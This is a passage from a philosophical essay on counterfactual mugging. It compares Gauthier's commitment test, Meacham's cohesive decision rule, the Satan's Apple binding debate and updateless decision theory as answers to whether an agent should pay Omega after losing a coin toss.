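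The verdict is the same however good the bet was. If Omega asked for $1 and offered $1 million, paying after tails would still leave her a dollar worse off than if she had made no commitment.

Gauthier's test gives the opposite result in a symmetric version of the mugging. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, but first gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin fallen the other way. Someone who plans to pay on both results ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin falls, while someone who plans to refuse on both gets nothing. Once she has the prize, she would be $100 better off refusing, so both standard theories still recommend refusing. But if she pays, she is far better off than if she had never made the plan, so by Gauthier's test she should pay.

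| Case | If she honours the commitment | If she had made none | Earlier view | 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Both farmers help each other | She harvests alone | Help | Help |
| Toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | Neither | Drink | Drink |
| Failed threat, if it was a good bet | No maintained lane | She maintains it alone | Carry it out | Do not |
| Unlucky assurance | 0 | 5 | Help | Refuse |
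| Mugging after tails | −$100 | $0 | Pay | Refuse |
| Symmetric mugging | $9,900 | $0 | Pay | Pay |

The test therefore distinguishes two situations that the usual argument for paying treats alike. In the symmetric game the agent pays $100 for a prize she has received, whereas in the original mugging she pays for one she might have received but did not.

### Commitments that belong to a policy

Gauthier softened the test by allowing commitments to form part of a wider policy. Suppose a firm adopts a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. On one occasion, retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy as a whole has been beneficial, retaliating still leaves the firm better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The softened test uses this comparison, which includes the benefits already received and those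 still expected.

This makes a large difference if the agent may meet Omega more than once. A single win of $10,000 covers 100 losses of $100. Even if her first toss lands tails, a policy of paying is worth an expected $4,950 at each future meeting. If the chance of one more meeting is above about 2 percent, she can pay the first $100 and still expect to be better off than with no policy.

Nesov stipulated that she will never meet Omega again. A policy that covers only this toss is no different from the original commitment and fails the test for the same reason. She would need a broader policy, such as keeping every commitment that was a good bet when she made it. If this policy has already gained her more than $100 through other risky assurances, she can pay Omega and still be better off than if she had never adopted it.

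Gauthier compared a commitment with having none, not with the best one available. He thought the buyer who offered $100 should pay, even though she would have done better by offering $50. A single mugging can therefore count as part of a policy if the agent really has adopted one that covers it and has gained enough from that policy elsewhere, even if she would have done better still with a policy that made an exception for Omega.

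It is strange, though, that her decision should then depend on her luck in unrelated matters. Two people could adopt the same policy for the same reasons, and only the one whose earlier bets had paid off would have reason to give Omega $100. Gauthier also gave no rule for deciding how broad a policy should be, although its breadth can determine whether a commitment passes his test.

Policies also cannot justify every bet with a high expected value. Gauthier considered an "apocalyptic threat", which is very unlikely to fail but would be disastrous for the person making it if she had to carry it out. The disaster would outweigh everything she had gained, or could expect to gain, from her policy of making threats. She would therefore not carry it out, so she cannot sincerely make it, even if making it would give her the best prospects.

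Gauthier admitted that his account can prevent someone from doing as well as she might. He considered returning to his earlier view, but an agent who held it would carry out an apocalyptic threat even though she knew it would lead her to disaster. He concluded that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee the best expected result from every point in time. His own was a compromise between what a person can gain by committing herself and what she knows when she has to act.

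### When the benefit has already arrived

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, notes that the 1994 test excludes many useful commitments. People who want to prevent a disaster may be unable to deter it because they are so averse to it. He also argues that neither version of Gauthier's theory can justify even the harvest assurance, because of what he calls the reversion problem.

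The farmer adopted her cooperative way of deliberating because it would get her the neighbour's help. Once he has helped, she would do better to go back to maximising straightforwardly. The same is true of someone who has already received the toxin money or Omega's $10,000. If a way of deliberating is rational only as long as it is the best one to have, none of them should keep her commitment.

A defender of Gauthier can answer that the farmer should judge her way of deliberating by all its effects on her, including the neighbour's help. Assessing it afresh after the neighbour has helped assumes something close to separability.

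MacIntosh proposes that people should change their aims when doing so would serve their current aims. The farmer should come to care more about keeping promises than about her original goals. She will then want to return the help, so she can sincerely say that she will. He applies this to threats as well as assurances. He expects many philosophers to call it bad faith, but he argues that treating it as irrational leads to contradictions.

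Unlike the 1994 test, this proposal would support paying in the planning version of the mugging. But it does so only by making the agent care more about keeping to her plan than about $100, and the puzzle was about someone who does not. It also doesn't support paying if she first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, when changing her aims can no longer win her the prize. In that case she has made no commitment either, so by Gauthier's test she should keep her $100.

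## When no plan was made: binding and Meacham's cohesive rule

An agent who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed has no plan to carry out resolutely and no commitment to assess by Gauthier's test. Anyone who thinks she should pay must explain why a plan she never made should govern her choice. Meacham offers an explanation in his cohesive decision theory. He proposed it in reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had described agents whose choices are each rational but together lead to disaster.

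### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple.

In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Satan makes each offer in half the time of the one before, so he finishes them all in two minutes.

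Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she gains 1/2 by taking the first. If she takes finitely many others, one more will not get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, refusing this one will not save her. The same reasoning applies to every piece, but if she takes them all, she ends up with

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

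What she should do depends on how she makes the decision.

| Eve's situation | What Arntzenius and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| She decides about all the pieces at once | Take some large finite number |
| She decides piece by piece and can bind herself | Bind herself to some large finite number |
| She cannot bind herself, but expects that taking the first piece would cause her to take them all and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all | Refuse the first piece |
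| She cannot bind herself, and her choices do not influence her later ones | Take every piece |

When Eve decides all at once, Satan's argument fails because she has infinitely many options. Someone choosing among finitely many outfits has a best one, so if her green trousers improve every outfit, the best outfit must include them. Eve has no best selection, since she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. She can therefore leave a piece out without making a mistake, even though taking it would have been better.

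A plan doesn't help her in the last case in the table. Suppose she resolves to take a million pieces and then stop. When Satan offers the next one, she can still change her mind, and taking it is worth more than refusing it. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might disagree, because if the advisers think alike, one adviser's refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and reject this reasoning.

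They conclude that rationality requires Eve to take every piece. She suffers because she lacks a useful ability, and she has made no error.

### Can a series of rational choices be irrational?

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that sequences of choices have their own norms. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, so a norm that applied only to the sequence could not motivate anyone. They would therefore reject the objection that Eve's whole sequence is irrational even though each of her choices is rational.

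Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends a similar view. He calls a series of acts a Tragic Sequence if the agent prefers each act when the time comes, but at every time prefers some other available series to the whole. One of his examples is Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a leftist who knows he will become a rightist. He can commit $50,000 to left-wing causes now, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each donation looks best to him when he makes it, but he always prefers making neither to making both, because the two would cancel out.

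Hedden argues that a person's options must be things she can do and believes she can do, and must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Only the decisions she can make now meet these conditions. She can decide now on a series of future acts, but if she expects to reconsider later, that decision may achieve nothing. Hedden compares a person's successive selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both choose rationally and still get a result they both dislike.

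Refusing Omega is not a Tragic Sequence, because the agent does not prefer paying throughout. Before the toss she would have preferred the policy of paying, but once the coin has landed tails she prefers having refused. Eve, by contrast, prefers taking no pieces to taking all of them, and she has this preference before, during and after Satan's offers. Someone could therefore reject Hedden's view of sequences and still need a further argument for paying.

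The reasoning of Arntzenius and colleagues implies that an agent should bind herself to pay in the mugging if this will cause Omega to predict payment. If she has not bound herself, she should refuse after tails, even if she had planned to pay. In the surprise version she never had a chance to bind herself, so she should keep her $100.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham extracts a general claim, which he calls the Binding Principle, from Arntzenius and colleagues' defence of Eve. According to this principle, if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position.

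Under the principle, missing Omega's prize would count against some theories but not others. An evidential theorist would bind herself to pay if she could, so missing the prize would not count against her theory. A causal theorist would not bind herself if Omega had made its prediction before she was born, so she does badly even when binding is available, and that does count against her theory.

Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the power to bind herself changes her decision problem. If Eve could bind herself, she would have options that she lacks in the original story. Even if a theory gives her good advice in the new problem, that does not improve its advice in the original one.

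He supports this with an analogy to mixed acts, in which an agent lets a chance device choose for her. In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. If he decides on Damascus, he has reason to think Aleppo is safer, and if he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Damascus is safer, so causal decision theory gives him no stable answer. Some of its defenders reply that he could toss a coin. This helps only if Death can't predict how the coin will land. The man then has an even chance of surviving, whereas in the original story he had almost none. Meacham thinks such a coin would be useful, as omniscience would be, but a theory must also advise people who have neither.

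Schwarz accepts the analogy but is somewhat sympathetic to the opposite conclusion. He has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he thinks they may also need to be able to bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues, by contrast, say that being unable to bind oneself is not a defect in rationality. On either view, a bound agent handing Omega $100 is not an example of a rational decision to pay, because by then she is only carrying out a plan and has nothing left to decide.

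A principle close to the one Meacham rejects is more plausible. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to count that result against any particular rule. Meacham replies that some rules do keep Eve in the Garden without binding, and constructs one to prove it.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with a sure loss, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if appeals to binding and other proposed solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. Eve's disaster would then not be a reason to look for a new decision rule.

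### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's rule tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that selects an available act for every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current credences, her utilities and her options. It is a policy that covers everything she might ever face. The cohesive expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS is

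CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be, ic is the agent's initial credences, and iu is her initial utilities. As with ordinary expected utility, the placeholder ic(w : CS) can be read evidentially or causally. The agent should find a strategy with the highest total and perform the act it selects for the problem she is in.

Eve can follow a strategy of stopping after a hundred pieces. She needs no willpower or earlier plan, because the rule applies directly to each choice. The rule permits her to stop but doesn't require it, whereas resolute choice requires her to stop if she has planned to.

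The rule also helps evidential theorists in a betting example by Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whatever she is told, an evidential theorist backs the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she wins and costs less if she loses. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. The evidential form of the cohesive rule recommends backing the Yankees every time, for an expected gain of $7.

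In the surprise version of the mugging, let m be the agent's initial credence that she will meet Nesov's Omega. On the evidential reading, a strategy that includes paying on tails has an expected gain of m × $4,950, and one that includes refusing gains her nothing. Paying is therefore better for any m above zero, provided nothing else depends on her response. She need not have thought about Omega beforehand, because a comprehensive strategy already covers the problem, so there is no need to imagine a planner who knows about Omega but has not yet seen the coin.

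The causal reading supports paying only if Omega's prediction is an effect of her strategy. Omega makes the prediction before she acts, so it can be an effect only if following the strategy includes already being disposed to pay at the time Omega examines her. If Omega made its prediction before she was born, her strategy cannot influence it. Paying then loses her $100 on tails and gains her nothing on heads, so under the causal form of the rule she should refuse.

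### Which credences are initial?

Meacham considers several meanings for "initial". The agent's initial credences could be the first she ever had, but he finds it arbitrary that these should matter more than her last. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. A third possibility is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

The choice can change whether the agent should pay. Suppose Omega tossed the coin long ago and the agent came into existence already certain that it had landed tails. If the rule uses her first credences, which give heads a probability of zero, a strategy of paying can only lose money, so she should refuse. If it instead uses the credences she should have with no evidence, presumably even odds for a fair coin, then she should pay under the evidential form of the rule. On some views, people with no evidence may rationally have different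 credences, so under the rule it could be right for one person to pay and another to refuse the same request.

Even with a fair coin, the verdict depends on what other predictors she might have met, such as No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose she is initially certain that she will meet exactly one of the two, and p is her credence that it will be No-mega. As before, refusing Omega is better once p exceeds about one third. If she initially thinks the two equally likely, refusing has an expected value of $5,000 and paying has one of $2,475.

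A policy of paying only when Omega is certainly there does not help, because No-mega rewards people who would refuse to pay in exactly that situation. When the agent chooses, she knows that she has met Omega and that No-mega will never pay her. The cohesive rule requires her to ignore this when she evaluates strategies, just as it requires her to ignore that the coin landed tails. It can therefore require her to refuse for the sake of a prize she knows she will not receive.

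Schwarz raises a similar problem for people who would bind themselves in advance to take one box in every Newcomb problem. In what he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it has found that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think that the original problem is more likely than this one.

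A commenter on his post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. The cohesive rule can accommodate such experience, because a strategy can make paying conditional on having had it. The relevant p is then the initial credence in No-mega conditional on having had that experience. But the experience would have to be about predictors who reward people for paying after a lost toss, and ordinary dealings with trustworthy people may reveal little about such predictors.

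### What the rule costs

Meacham acknowledges two counterintuitive results. One arises in Gibbard and Harper's problem with transparent boxes. The evidential form of the cohesive rule requires an agent to take only the first box, whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable, this strategy has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. But one time in a hundred she will see that the first box is empty, and the rule still requires her to take only that box and leave $1,000 behind.

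If she instead takes one box when the first is full and both when it is empty, the predictor will be right whether or not it fills the first box. Meacham assumes that a predictor with this choice would be stingy and leave the box empty, so she would get only $1,000.

Higher stakes make the result harder to accept, as in an example that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* adapts from William MacAskill. An agent sees a live bomb in the left-hand box, and taking the right-hand box would cover her home in glitter. Omega left the bomb because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing it, and such predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. If she would initially accept that tiny risk of burning to death to avoid a few hours of cleaning, the rule requires her to take the left-hand box. The paper calls Meacham's theory the closest academic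 relative of functional decision theory, which is itself related to updateless decision theory.

A defender can reply that an agent who follows the rule will almost certainly never see the bomb. This is a good reason to adopt the strategy, but it is little comfort to someone who already sees the bomb. The agent facing Omega has the same complaint about a smaller loss, though hers was not improbable, since her policy had a 50% chance of costing her $100.

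The other problem concerns Meacham's alcoholic, who likes the bar but expects to give in and drink there. Under ordinary expected utility theory he should stay at home, but under the cohesive rule he should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The calculation assumes that he will follow this strategy, however likely he is to drink.

This could be expensive in the planning version of the mugging. Suppose Omega charges $1,000 to enter the game, and the agent expects to refuse after tails. Under the rule, she should enter because entering and paying would be worth $3,950. If she is right that she would refuse, she loses the $1,000. This problem doesn't arise in the surprise version because she makes only one decision.

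### Why should old credences rule?

Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He replies that they may be assuming that being reasonable means maximising ordinary expected utility, which is the theory in dispute. If being reasonable means following the cohesive rule, an agent who follows it is doing what is reasonable given her current credences. What she has learned still matters under the rule, because the strategy can select different acts as her credences change.

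One might instead ask why anyone should believe the rule. Meacham answers that we are justified in believing it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This is a fair argument in Satan's Apple, where nearly everyone wants Eve to stay in the Garden, but it is less useful in the mugging, where intuitions conflict. The rule's success with Eve gives some support to paying Omega, but Eve would be glad to have followed the rule, while the agent who pays Omega only loses money by following it.

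Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* offers a justification that relies less on intuitions about particular acts. Demski treats a decision problem as a test that compares how well different decision procedures do on average. A procedure that pays Omega does better by that standard because it collects the prize on heads. Someone who refuses to pay can accept this result and still deny that it answers her question. She is deciding what to do after tails, and the average includes winnings from heads, which she knows did not come up.

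### The likeness to updateless decision theory

Meacham's rule closely resembles updateless decision theory. According to Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the optimal agent has the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution over world-histories. A comprehensive strategy is also such a mapping, and Meacham likewise evaluates it without conditioning on what the agent has learned. The two ideas emerged at about the same time. A draft of Meacham's article dates from May 2009, the year Nesov posted the mugging.

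GreaterWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits Wei Dai with inventing the theory. In an online exchange with Dai, Sylvester Kollin described the two forms of Meacham's rule as essentially updateless causal and updateless evidential decision theory. Dai agreed, but pointed out that his own proposal also treats an agent's decision as the output of an algorithm. Omega can predict her decision by working out the same algorithm's output. She can then treat her choice and the prediction as two results of one calculation, even if Omega made the prediction before she was born. In that case, she would refuse under the causal form of Meacham's rule but pay under Dai's theory.

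The algorithmic view also raises the question of what the initial credences should include. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, treats an odd digit as tails, and the digit is odd. If the agent's initial credences already reflect every mathematical truth, they give an even digit a probability of zero, and she should refuse. To recommend paying, an updateless theorist needs initial credences that leave some arithmetic uncertain. Causal and evidential theorists need only the agent's current state of mind, while the updateless theory needs a prior, which Demski considers a real drawback. Demski also lists which mathematical truths the prior should reflect among the theory's main unsolved problems.

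Meacham has a partial answer to this complaint. In a second version of his rule, the agent uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that her initial credences were icᵢ. Everything in the formula now depends on her present state of mind, so she can apply the rule without remembering her initial credences. But she still needs a view about what they were, and if they are the ones she ought to have without evidence, she must work out what those are.

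Dai is unsure whether his updateless decision theory is on the right track, and told Kollin that he sees the mugging more as an interesting puzzle than as a problem with a definitive answer. One of his doubts is that the theory evaluates whole world-histories, so it doesn't allow for someone to care especially about the outcome in the world where she finds herself. If caring in this way is legitimate, an agent who knows the coin fell tails may have a reason to keep her $100 that the theory excludes.
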